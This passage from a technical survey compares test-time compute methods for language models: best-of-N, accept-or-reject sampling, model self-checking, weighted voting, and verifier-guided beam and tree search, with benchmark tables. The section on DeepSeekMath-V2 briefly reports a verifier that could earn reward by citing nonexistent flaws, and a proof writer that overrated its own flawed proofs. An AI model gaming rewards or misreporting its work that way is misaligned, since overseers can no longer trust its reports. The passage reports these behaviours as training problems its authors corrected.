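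The two methods need different numbers of samples to reach that limit. With a perfect verifier and p = 0.1, accept-or-reject sampling takes ten samples on average and always returns a correct answer. Best-of-N with ten samples succeeds only 65% of the time, because it keeps sampling after it has found a correct answer and stops at ten even if it hasn't found one.

Dorner and colleagues proved that accept-or-reject sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct as answers with lower scores. Under the same condition, the accuracy of best-of-N never falls as N grows, so the declines seen with reward models can only happen when the scores violate this condition. In practice, best-of-N has the advantage of using a fixed number of samples, which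 it can draw all at once.

Results with few samples do not determine the limit, because a small budget requires a lenient threshold and the limit depends on how the verifier behaves at the strictest thresholds. The next table shows two invented verifiers, both with concave curves, for a problem with p = 0.2.

| Wrong answers accepted | Verifier A: correct answers accepted | A: average samples | A: accuracy | Verifier B: correct answers accepted | B: average samples | B: accuracy |
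|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 20% | 100% | 1.0 | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 1.7 | 33% | 100% | 1.7 | 33% |
| 20% | 100% | 2.8 | 56% | 100% | 2.8 | 56% |
| 2% | 10% | 27.8 | 56% | 80% | 5.7 | 91% |

The verifiers perform identically up to an average of 2.8 samples. Beyond that, A never improves, while B reaches 91% accuracy with twice as many samples. Dorner and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Even if an experimenter knows the accuracy at every budget up to some point and the ROC curve is concave, accuracy at larger budgets may stay the same or rise to 100%. Without concavity, it could also fall to zero.

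Experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500 tested the theory, using Qwen3 and Llama models to write answers and rate them from 0 to 10. For individual questions, with the ROC curve estimated from 1,000 answers, the formulas closely matched the measured accuracy of both methods. Across each full test set, accept-or-reject sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. On GSM8K, with Qwen3-1.7B writing the answers, a 32B verifier gave the same accuracy as a 4B verifier when there were only a few answers per question, and higher accuracy as the number of answers grew.

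## Language models checking their own answers: how to split the budget

Running a test suite takes very little compute compared with generating a program. When a language model does the checking, each check is a long generated text and can take more compute than another attempt at the problem. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to decide how much of it to use for generating solutions and how much for checking them.

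### How a model checks an answer

The model receives the problem and one candidate solution, writes a critique of the reasoning, and ends with a verdict such as yes or no. Critiques vary from run to run, so the system collects several for each solution and averages the verdicts into a score. A solution that passes 40 of 50 checks scores 0.8. The system returns the solution with the highest score. This is best-of-N with a verifier that can improve with more computation, because averaging reduces random errors. More checks do not help if the model overlooks the same mistake in every critique.

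Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested this on a large scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, both solved and checked:

1. It wrote 200 solutions to each problem.
2. It checked each solution 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors.
3. If the top three solutions scored within 5% of one another and disagreed on the answer, it compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. Each comparison located the point where two solutions diverged and judged which was right there.
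4. The system returned the solution with the highest score or, after a comparison, the one that won the most pairings.

The table shows the number of problems solved.

| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 samples with checks | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
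| Coverage with 200 samples | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

Each result comes from a single run, and the AIME set is tiny. The direct comparisons were important on MATH, where checking without them solved 457 problems, three fewer than voting.

Checking can find a correct answer that majority voting would miss. On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1. The correct solution scored 0.98 when checked, compared with 0.76 for the highest-scoring wrong answer and 0.36 for the most common answer.

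Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of solutions and checks, leaving out the direct comparisons. Accuracy rose most when both increased together. With 50 checks per solution, accuracy rose with the number of solutions even on questions where at least one solution was correct. They had expected more solutions to make selection harder, because more of them would be wrong. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is also rigorous and clearly written, and so easier to verify.

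Without special prompting, the models were poor at checking solutions. On a set of difficult cases left over from the experiments, GPT-4o recognized only 31% of wrong solutions as wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 22.5%. When shown a correct and a wrong solution together, GPT-4o picked the correct one 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview recognized 69% of wrong solutions and picked the correct one in 84.5% of pairs. Telling Gemini to rewrite each solution before checking it cut the error rate on AIME problems from about 11% to 7%, but made little difference on MATH.

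Each check used about 13,000 tokens, so 10,000 checks used 130 million tokens and cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time. Screening out weak solutions after ten checks reduced the cost to $200. Using the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash for the checks reduced it to $12, roughly the cost of a vote over 500 Pro solutions. That version solved 7 AIME problems and 84 reasoning problems, more than a vote over 1,000 solutions, but did no better than voting on the other two tests.

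### Comparing checks with votes at equal cost

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted the cost of checking in every comparison. If the same model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, the total cost is

C = S(1 + λV),

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution, and the unit is the cost of one solution. For voting, V is zero.

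In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated solutions to 128 MATH problems, and a version of the same model trained on critiques by GPT-4o checked them. With 32 checks per solution, checking matched the accuracy of voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each check was twice as long as a solution, so each checked solution took 65 times as much computation as a solution in a vote. With equal computation, voting was more accurate until its accuracy leveled off. The next table shows how much more computation checking needed than voting had used to reach its best accuracy.

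| Model and test | To match voting | To beat voting | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | nearly double |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Checking was most worthwhile on hard problems and with good checkers. Training the 8B model to check answers, rather than only prompting it to, cut the computation it needed by a factor of up to 16. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, needed the smallest multiple of voting's computation to beat voting, even without such training.

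Singhi and colleagues also measured how the best split between solutions and checks changes as the computation budget C grows. For the 8B model on MATH, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the computation, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

### One budget spent both ways

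Suppose a developer has enough compute to generate 260 solutions, and each check takes twice as much compute as a solution. The developer could generate all 260 and take a majority vote, or generate 52 solutions with two checks each, 20 with six each, or 4 with 32 each. Assume that each check approves a correct solution 80% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time, independently of the other checks.

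On problem A, the model gives the correct answer in 30% of samples and its most common wrong answer in 20%. On problem B, it gives the correct answer in 10% of samples and the same wrong answer in 30%. All other wrong answers differ from one another. The table shows the chance of returning the correct answer.

| How the budget is spent | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 260 solutions, majority vote | 99% | practically 0 |
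| 52 solutions, 2 checks each | 75% | 44% |
| 20 solutions, 6 checks each | 98% | 77% |
| 4 solutions, 32 checks each | 76% | 34% |

With two checks per solution on problem B, about four wrong solutions and three correct ones pass both checks. With 32 checks per solution, the scores are almost perfectly reliable, but there are only four solutions, and two times out of three none of them is correct.

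Voting is more accurate than checking on problem A when the budget is smaller. With a budget equivalent to 15 solutions, voting is right 71% of the time, compared with 53% for generating three solutions and checking each twice. The example also overstates the benefit of checking, because a real model tends to repeat its mistakes when it checks the same solution again.

### Votes weighted by a cheap verifier

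A verifier that only outputs a score takes far less computation than one that writes a critique. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score a solution after reading it once. Scoring 32 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, took 2% of the computation needed to write them. On an Nvidia H100 chip, scoring them took 1.7 seconds, compared with 24 minutes to write them. Having a 32-billion-parameter verifier write one critique of each solution would have taken about one and a half times as much computation as writing the solutions.

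The small verifier was too unreliable to choose an answer alone, so Montgomery and colleagues combined its scores with the vote in two ways. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Pessimistic verification uses the average score but subtracts a penalty from rare answers. An answer given by n of the N samples gets

average score − α · ln N / (n + 1),

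with α set to 0.5 in the experiments.

On the cookie problem, weighted voting gives the wrong answer, 3, a score of 1.77 and the correct answer, 6, a score of 1.48, because the extra vote for 3 outweighs its lower verifier scores. Pessimistic verification returns the correct answer, with a score of 0.39 for 6 and 0.33 for 3. It can still choose a wrong answer despite the penalty. If the verifier had given the only sample that answered 5 a score of 0.95, 5 would have won with 0.43.

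The next table shows accuracy with 32 samples per problem.

| Selection method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 65.6% |

Both combinations beat plain voting by about two percentage points on each test, with almost no extra compute. They did so on GPQA even though the verifier was trained only on mathematics. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of best-of-N levelled off and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the combined methods kept improving slowly.

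With two written critiques per solution on AIME 2025, critiques overtook the low-compute scores at a budget of about 22 minutes per problem on one H100. At 14 minutes, the low-compute scores were ahead by 15.3 points, because they left nearly the whole budget for generating solutions.

### A theoretical argument for verifiers

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove that methods with a verifier can improve relative to methods without one as budgets grow. Their result is about training methods and doesn't compare checking with majority voting. The method without a verifier trains a model to imitate n correct solutions. The verifier-based method labels n of the model's own attempts as right or wrong, trains a verifier on those labels, and uses the verifier's scores to improve the model.

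The model may write up to H tokens and earns a point for every token position from the moment it reaches a correct solution, so faster solutions earn more. Ignoring constants and logarithms, imitation can fall short of the best achievable reward by H/√n, where n is the amount of training data, while the method with a verifier falls short by at most H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall from imitation can grow as √H, while the limit on the verifier method's shortfall stays constant.

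The proof needs two assumptions about the original model:

- Its correct solutions vary widely in how many tokens they use. This makes them hard to imitate from a limited number of examples.
- It has a reasonable chance of producing an attempt that is clearly better than its own average on the same problem. Otherwise the verifier would have nothing better to find.

The maximum reward is about H, so a gap of √H becomes a smaller share of it as H grows, and the theorem alone does not show that the difference in accuracy widens. The experiments on MATH, however, support the claim. With Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, best-of-N with a trained verifier needed about an eighth of the test-time computation that imitation needed to reach the same accuracy. Setlur and colleagues also found that imitation was about two points better on the problems where solutions varied least.

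### Stronger checkers in 2026

By 2026, results had come to favor checking when the checker is stronger than the solver, but small models checking their own work could still do worse than a majority vote. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) drew four solutions per problem from models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. If the answers disagreed, a checker received one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and chose among them in a single call. The checker was either the solver itself or gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model.

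| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Solver checks, structured form | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, same form | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, free-form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Coverage with four samples | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The structured form required the checker to quote the facts each solution relied on and test every condition. The researchers designed it to improve accuracy, but the same checker did better when it could reason freely. Half of the problems were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had helped validate by solving them. This could have favored that model, but its gains were similar on the unaltered half.

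The weak checkers did harm because their approval was not strong enough evidence to overturn a majority vote. On a GSM8K development set, an answer with three of the four votes was correct 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was correct 9.7% of the time. The odds of being correct were therefore about 32 times as high for the majority answer. A checker's approval justifies overturning a three-to-one vote only if the checker is more than 32 times as likely to approve a correct solution as a wrong one. This ratio was 1.6 for the small models when they checked their own solutions, and 47.5 for gpt-oss-120b. To break a two-two tie, a checker needs only a ratio above one.

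The free-form checks increased the number of tokens by 21% to 69%. gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so each takes roughly as much arithmetic as a token from the solvers. Agrawal and colleagues did not compare the checks with a larger vote that used the same amount of computation, but the fourth sample had raised voting accuracy by at most 1.4 points, so a few more votes probably would not have closed the gap.

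They also didn't measure how well gpt-oss-120b would do if it answered the questions itself. A strong verifier may be more useful as a solver, as *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found with questions about videos. On the TempCompass benchmark, the verifier was more accurate answering alone than choosing among another model's answers, but on MLVU-Test, majority voting beat the verifier's own answers. The paper recommends measuring both on a small labeled set before using a verifier.

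A better procedure can also improve self-checking. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models rate two of their own solutions at a time, because scores given to solutions in isolation are hard to compare. Comparing every pair of 16 solutions would take 120 comparisons, so they used only 16 to 48. The method first compares each solution a minimum number of times, then matches solutions with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and gives more weight to decisive wins. With the same total number of calls, this was up to 10% more accurate than scoring solutions one by one on programming and mathematics tests. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports consistent gains from training a model to judge its own answers and then combining those judgments with a majority vote.

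### Proofs that a vote cannot settle

Since voting can't choose between proofs written in ordinary language, systems that write them make many more checks than attempts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. It then uses the critiques to revise the best proofs, stopping when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a US undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar procedure with 128 initial proofs.

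The ability to check came from training. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier earned a reward for matching their scores. It could still earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but citing flaws that didn't exist, so Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier to judge whether the reported flaws were real. When the proof writer wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found errors, so the researchers made about a quarter of its reward depend on accurate self-assessment.

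*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. In the first round, three versions of the model wrote a total of 384 proofs per problem. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks.

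To test this rule, the researchers applied several alternatives to 300 proofs from practice problems, most of them difficult to judge. A jury of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which proofs were correct.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 judgments, original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| 8 of 8, fine-tuned model | 4.5% | 69.1% |
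| 16 of 16, two specialized models | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16, same two models | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16, same two models | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strictest two-model rule rejects four out of five correct proofs, but this does much less harm than accepting a wrong proof, which ends the search. A rejected correct proof usually keeps a high average score, so the system can revise it in the next round or submit it if nothing better appears.

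More attempts by the same model were a poor use of the budget. On the 30 practice problems, doubling one model's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the jury's total score for the top-ranked proofs from 135 to 139 out of 210. Adding 64 attempts by a differently trained version instead used about the same number of tokens and raised the total to 159.

More checks do not correct mistakes that all the checkers share. In the practice run, the three Nemotron versions gave full marks in all 24 of their judgments to a proof based on a false symmetry argument. The system accepted the proof, but the jury gave it no marks. At the Olympiad, the system scored its own proofs at about 32 points, two more than the official result, because it overrated its proofs of the two hardest problems. Moshkov and colleagues later had the jury of models from three other companies grade the same proofs, and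 its total was also about 32.

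## Step-by-step search guided by a verifier

A verifier that can score unfinished solutions lets a system abandon a solution after its first bad step and use the saved computation on better ones. But a mistakenly low score can also make the system discard a solution that would have been right. In experiments on mathematics, this kind of search solved more problems than independent sampling when there were few attempts, and fewer when there were many.

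### Training a model to score steps

A process reward model needs training examples with a label on each step. In the most direct method, people read solutions and mark each step as right or wrong. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that the training examples usually stop at the first wrong step. The model therefore learns the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the whole solution is correct, so a solution with steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has about a 0.68 chance of being correct.

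The alternative is to have the model finish a partial solution many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose a solution to the cookie problem begins, correctly, with "four batches of two dozen make eight dozen". If 12 of 16 completions reach the right answer, the label for that step is 0.75. Nobody has to read the solutions, but the method needs problems with known answers and a lot of sampling. At 16 completions per step, labeling a ten-step solution takes up to 160 completions.

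A human label records whether the step is right, while a success count records how often this model succeeds from that point. A correct step gets a low count if the model usually goes wrong later, and a wrong step can get a high count if the model often corrects itself.

Developers can also avoid step labels by training an outcome value model on finished solutions, labeled only by whether the final answer is right. The model learns to predict how likely a solution is to end correctly from any point in it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found such a model competitive at guiding search on two mathematics tests, and much better than a process reward model trained on automatically generated step labels. The paper's own method, which combines both kinds of training signal, did better still, by 4.9% in the widest search.

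Good step labels remain scarce. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a 2026 survey, describes human labels as costly and automatic ones as limited to narrow domains such as mathematics.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, b, and considers K candidates at each step:

1. Write K different first steps.
2. Score every candidate with the verifier.
3. Keep the b candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
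4. Write K/b continuations of each one, which brings the number back to K.
5. Repeat from the second stage until the b solutions are complete, then choose among them.

The next table shows the first round of a small search on the cookie problem, with K = 4 and b = 2. The scores are invented. Sharing four batches of two dozen cookies among 16 people gives each person six.

| First step | Correct? | Score | Result |
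|---|---|---|---|
| Four batches of a dozen make 48 cookies | no | 0.71 | kept |
| Two dozen cookies make 24 in all | no | 0.66 | kept |
| Each batch has 24 cookies | yes | 0.62 | discarded |
| Four plus two makes six dozen | no | 0.15 | discarded |

The search then generates two continuations of each remaining candidate. The best are "48 ÷ 16 = 3", with a score of 0.92, and "24 ÷ 16 = 1.5", with 0.88. Both divisions are correct, so these scores don't reflect the error at the start of each solution. The search returns 3. If the correct first step had scored 0.67 instead of 0.62, the search would have kept it and could have gone on to calculate 96 cookies and reach the right answer.

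With independent sampling, the model would have finished all four solutions. The problem would then have counted as solved under pass@4, unless the model made a later mistake in the third solution.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Beam search cannot return to a candidate it has discarded. Monte Carlo tree search can, because it stores every partial solution in a tree and decides repeatedly which one to extend:

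1. Choose: start from the problem and move down the tree, at each branching point taking the most promising continuation.
2. Expand: write one or more new steps from the partial solution at the end of that route.
3. Evaluate: score the result with the verifier, in some versions after finishing the solution first.
4. Update: add the score to the running average of every earlier step on the route, and add one to each step's visit count.

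A common rule for the first stage, described by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, takes the continuation with the highest value of

v + c·√(log n / (m + 1)),

where v is the continuation's average score, m is its number of visits, n is the number of visits to the step before it, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose n = 10 and c = 0.5. A continuation with an average of 0.7 after eight visits gets 0.95, and one with an average of 0.5 after a single visit gets 1.04. The search therefore tries the second, even though its average is lower, because one score is weak evidence.

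Being able to go back takes a lot of compute because, with four continuations of every step, there are about a million possible partial solutions at depth ten. A search with limited compute tends to use most of it near the top of the tree and then complete the best partial solutions without further checking.

### Search against best-of-N

The best-known comparison of search with best-of-N, from 2024, is *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems and trained a process reward model by counting successful completions. Search and best-of-N both used this reward model and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by its scores, so the comparison measured the accuracy of the selected answer, not coverage.

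Beam search was more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it eventually became less accurate. To see why, the researchers drew 2,048 samples per question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by success rate. They compared budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions.

| Questions | Result |
|---|---|
| Easiest two groups | beam search lost accuracy at larger budgets, best-of-N did not |
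| Next two groups | beam search was consistently ahead |
| Hardest group | no method made meaningful progress |

On easy questions, the model already produces many correct solutions, and a longer search mainly finds solutions that the reward model overrates. Some solutions found by the search repeated steps that added no information, and others were only one or two steps long. On harder questions, correct solutions are rare enough that guidance is worth the risk of finding overrated ones.

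Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which generates up to three further steps before scoring a candidate. This should make the scores more reliable, but it takes up to four times as many samples, and it generally did worse than the other methods when all were given the same number of samples.

Since the better method depended on difficulty and budget, the researchers chose between beam search and best-of-N separately for each difficulty group. This "compute-optimal" choice nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with up to four times less computation, for example with 16 solutions instead of 64. That saving doesn't count the computation used to estimate difficulty. The researchers estimated it from either the answer key or the reward model's average score, and both methods took 2,048 samples per question, 128 times as many as the 16 solutions. A usable system would need an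 estimate that takes much less computation. With the reward model's estimates, the benefit also shrank at larger budgets.

### Search with a small model or one answer from a large one

Snell and colleagues then asked whether a developer should train a larger model or let a small one search. The larger model had about 14 times as many parameters and gave one answer. Its extra cost includes training, so the fair search budget depends on how much people will use the model. If a model writes R tokens in use for every token it saw in training, and the larger model is M times the size, the small model can use

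M + 1.5(M − 1)/R

times its ordinary computation per answer for the same total. The factor 1.5 comes from counting six operations per parameter for each training token and four for each token in use, two of which pay for the verifier.

| R | Computation the small model can use |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | 258 times |
| 0.40 | 63 times |
| 11 | 16 times |

Search was generally better on easy and medium questions, or when R was small. The larger model was usually better on the hardest two groups, and also when R was large, because its training compute was then spread over many answers. The formula somewhat favors search because it includes compute for a verifier that the larger model does not use. Without that compute, the figure in the last row would be about 9.

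PaLM 2 is long out of date, but Snell and colleagues note that two other groups reproduced the main findings with open Llama and Qwen models. Extra computation helped little on questions that the small model almost never solved.

### When repeated sampling overtakes search

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured coverage, rather than the accuracy of a selected answer, for both beam search and independent sampling. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH-500, and guided the beam search with either an outcome value model or a process reward model.

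With one finished solution per problem, search was more accurate than repeated sampling on both GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, search guided by the process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points, but it had fallen behind by the time each problem had 16 solutions, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search guided by the outcome value model at only four solutions.

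| Verifier | Search's deficit on GSM8K with 32 solutions | Deficit on MATH with 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | about 10 points | about 20 points |
| Process reward model | about 5 points | nearly 30 points |

The results by difficulty show how search's early lead relates to its later losses. The table gives search's coverage minus that of repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. MATH problems range from level 1, the easiest, to level 5. For the last two rows, the researchers left the tested level out of the training data.

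| MATH problems | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, untrained | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
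| Level 5, untrained | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With one solution, search helped most at the middle difficulty levels, much as it did for Snell and colleagues. With 32 solutions, search was behind at every level. The gap was much larger on hard problems than on easy ones, and in most cases larger still on problems unlike the training data. The process reward model did worse than the outcome value model, possibly because its training labels, from a public data set, were noisy and sometimes missing.

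Yu and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but search used more computation per solution. It generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept, so one solution took roughly as much generation as eight independent samples, not counting the verifier. At equal computation, search's early lead would be smaller and the crossover would come sooner.

Measuring coverage favors repeated sampling in settings without an exact checker. The comparison by Snell and colleagues is closer to the choice facing a user who needs one answer to an ordinary mathematics question. The studies therefore don't conflict, even though one finds search helpful on fairly hard problems and the other finds it far behind repeated sampling on them.

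### How pruning limits coverage

To find out where the search failed, Yu and colleagues examined runs that kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of four completions for GSM8K, or 16 for MATH, reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches guided by the outcome value model, the pool contained at least one valid candidate, but the value model discarded every valid one. In the rest, the language model failed to generate a valid candidate at some step.

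They also looked at the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. Larger pools contained a valid first step for more problems, but the share of problems for which the verifier kept one rose only slightly, leveled off or declined. Even when it could keep 16 candidates, it sometimes discarded every valid one. It failed most often when valid candidates were a small share of the pool, which is typical of hard problems.

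To see how this produces a crossover, suppose a solution requires ten selections, each of which keeps at least one valid candidate 90% of the time. All ten succeed with probability 0.9^10, or 35%. If a single independent sample is correct 5% of the time, coverage is 34% with eight samples, 37% with nine, and 81% with 32. Search does far better than a single sample, but if widening the beam doesn't make the selections more reliable, search stays at 35% and sampling overtakes it at nine samples. In practice, wider beams do make the selections more reliable, but not quickly enough to keep up with sampling.

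For independent samples, coverage depends only on the model that writes the solutions, and it never falls as samples are added. Neither is true of search, because the verifier selects which partial solutions the model completes. If the verifier always ranks correct beginnings too low to be kept, coverage on that problem stays at zero however many candidates the model writes. Adding candidates can also reduce coverage, since the verifier may rank a new wrong beginning above a correct one that it would otherwise have kept. When Yu and colleagues kept eight candidates and increased the number they chose from, search did not improve and sometimes got worse.

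The group-counting formula for pass@k doesn't apply to the finished solutions from one search either, because they share early steps and the search kept each one based on how it scored against the others. The formula would apply to independent searches, with p as the chance that one search succeeds.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of relying less on the verifier. The first picks candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. This increased the share of selections that kept a valid candidate by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.8 to 6.1 on MATH, and 5 to 12 on the untrained levels. The second finishes each candidate once and scores the complete solution with the same verifier. It worked best when it ignored the partial solution's score, with gains of 1.7 to 6.0 points. The researchers tested both methods only on individual selections, so these figures don't show how much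 coverage a full search would recover. Finishing every candidate would also use up much of the computation that pruning is meant to save.

### How accurate the scores need to be

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, relate the useful width of a beam to the quality of the verifier. They consider a pool of n candidates of which one is correct. Its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ, and the verifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every score. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores then exceeds their average by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

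n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²).

In these experiments, a beam of width k has k² candidates at each step, so the largest useful width is the square root of n, rounded down. A moderately better verifier allows a much wider search, with this width rising from 1 when Δ/σ is 1 to 4 when Δ/σ is 2.33 and 9 when Δ/σ is 3.

The formula gives the pool size at which the highest score among wrong candidates typically reaches the correct candidate's score. Search with a larger pool isn't necessarily worse than a single sample because, as with best-of-N, random noise of equal size in every score doesn't by itself cause a loss.

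The experiments compared scoring steps with a process reward model and scoring them with perplexity, which uses the model's own probabilities to measure how predictable its text is and needs no extra training. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects.

| Model | Single sample, then width 4 with perplexity | Single sample, then width 4 with the reward model |
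|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3%, then 71.4% | 71.7%, then 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7%, then 54.3% | 59.2%, then 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4%, then 38.5% | 42.3%, then 51.2% |

The same search helped all three models with one scorer but harmed two of them with the other. The gains are relative to a single sample, but a search of width 4 generates 16 candidates at each step, so the results don't show that search beats voting or best-of-N with equal compute. The widest setting took about a week on one A100 chip for each subject and repetition. The researchers stopped there without finding the point where the reward model's gains reverse.

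One suggested test before widening a search is to check how far apart the top two scores are. In one subject where perplexity supplied the scores, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of selections, so the choice was close to random. Another test that takes little compute is a small trial comparing width 2 with a single sample.

### Searches that go back, look ahead or stop early

Xu and colleagues tried to combine beam search's low compute requirements with the ability to return to earlier steps. Their width-limited tree search, published in November 2026, stores at most a fixed number of partial solutions at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search can extend only solutions at that depth or deeper. It can still backtrack, but the tree grows linearly with solution length instead of exponentially.

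The table shows each method's average accuracy over four tests, with the number of tokens generated per problem, in thousands, in brackets. Every method had a target of 16 finished solutions. The Llama model was given easier tests, and a trained process reward model judged its steps, while the Qwen models judged their own.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 54.3% (15) | 30.7% (39) | 38.8% (36) |
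| Beam search | 56.9% (10) | 34.4% (49) | 40.7% (48) |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 56.1% (65) | 35.0% (111) | 41.2% (115) |
| Width-limited tree search | 62.4% (21) | 38.4% (33) | 45.7% (30) |

Ordinary tree search was about as accurate as beam search but used two to six times as many tokens. The width-limited version was the most accurate with all three models. It also saved tokens, partly because a separate rule stops the search once enough finished solutions agree. In 19 of the successful AIME runs with Qwen3-14B, the search first reached a wrong final answer and then backtracked, which beam search can't do.

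The verifier mattered more than the choice of search method. When Llama scored its own steps in place of the trained reward model, the average accuracy of width-limited search dropped from 62.4% to 45.1%, well below best-of-N with the reward model.

Another approach is to predict which beginning will produce the best answer after many more attempts. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (February 2026), Li, Qian and Mou have a model write several 100-token beginnings and finish each one multiple times. They score the finished answers with an ordinary reward model, fit a normal curve to the highest scores from each beginning, and use it to predict the best score with a larger budget. They then use the rest of the budget on the beginning with the highest prediction.

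A beginning with a lower average score can be the better choice if its scores vary more and many answers are sampled from it. Suppose scores from beginning A are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those from beginning B are normally distributed with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected best score among two answers is 0.56 for A and 0.35 for B, but among 100 answers it is 2.5 for A and 3.3 for B.

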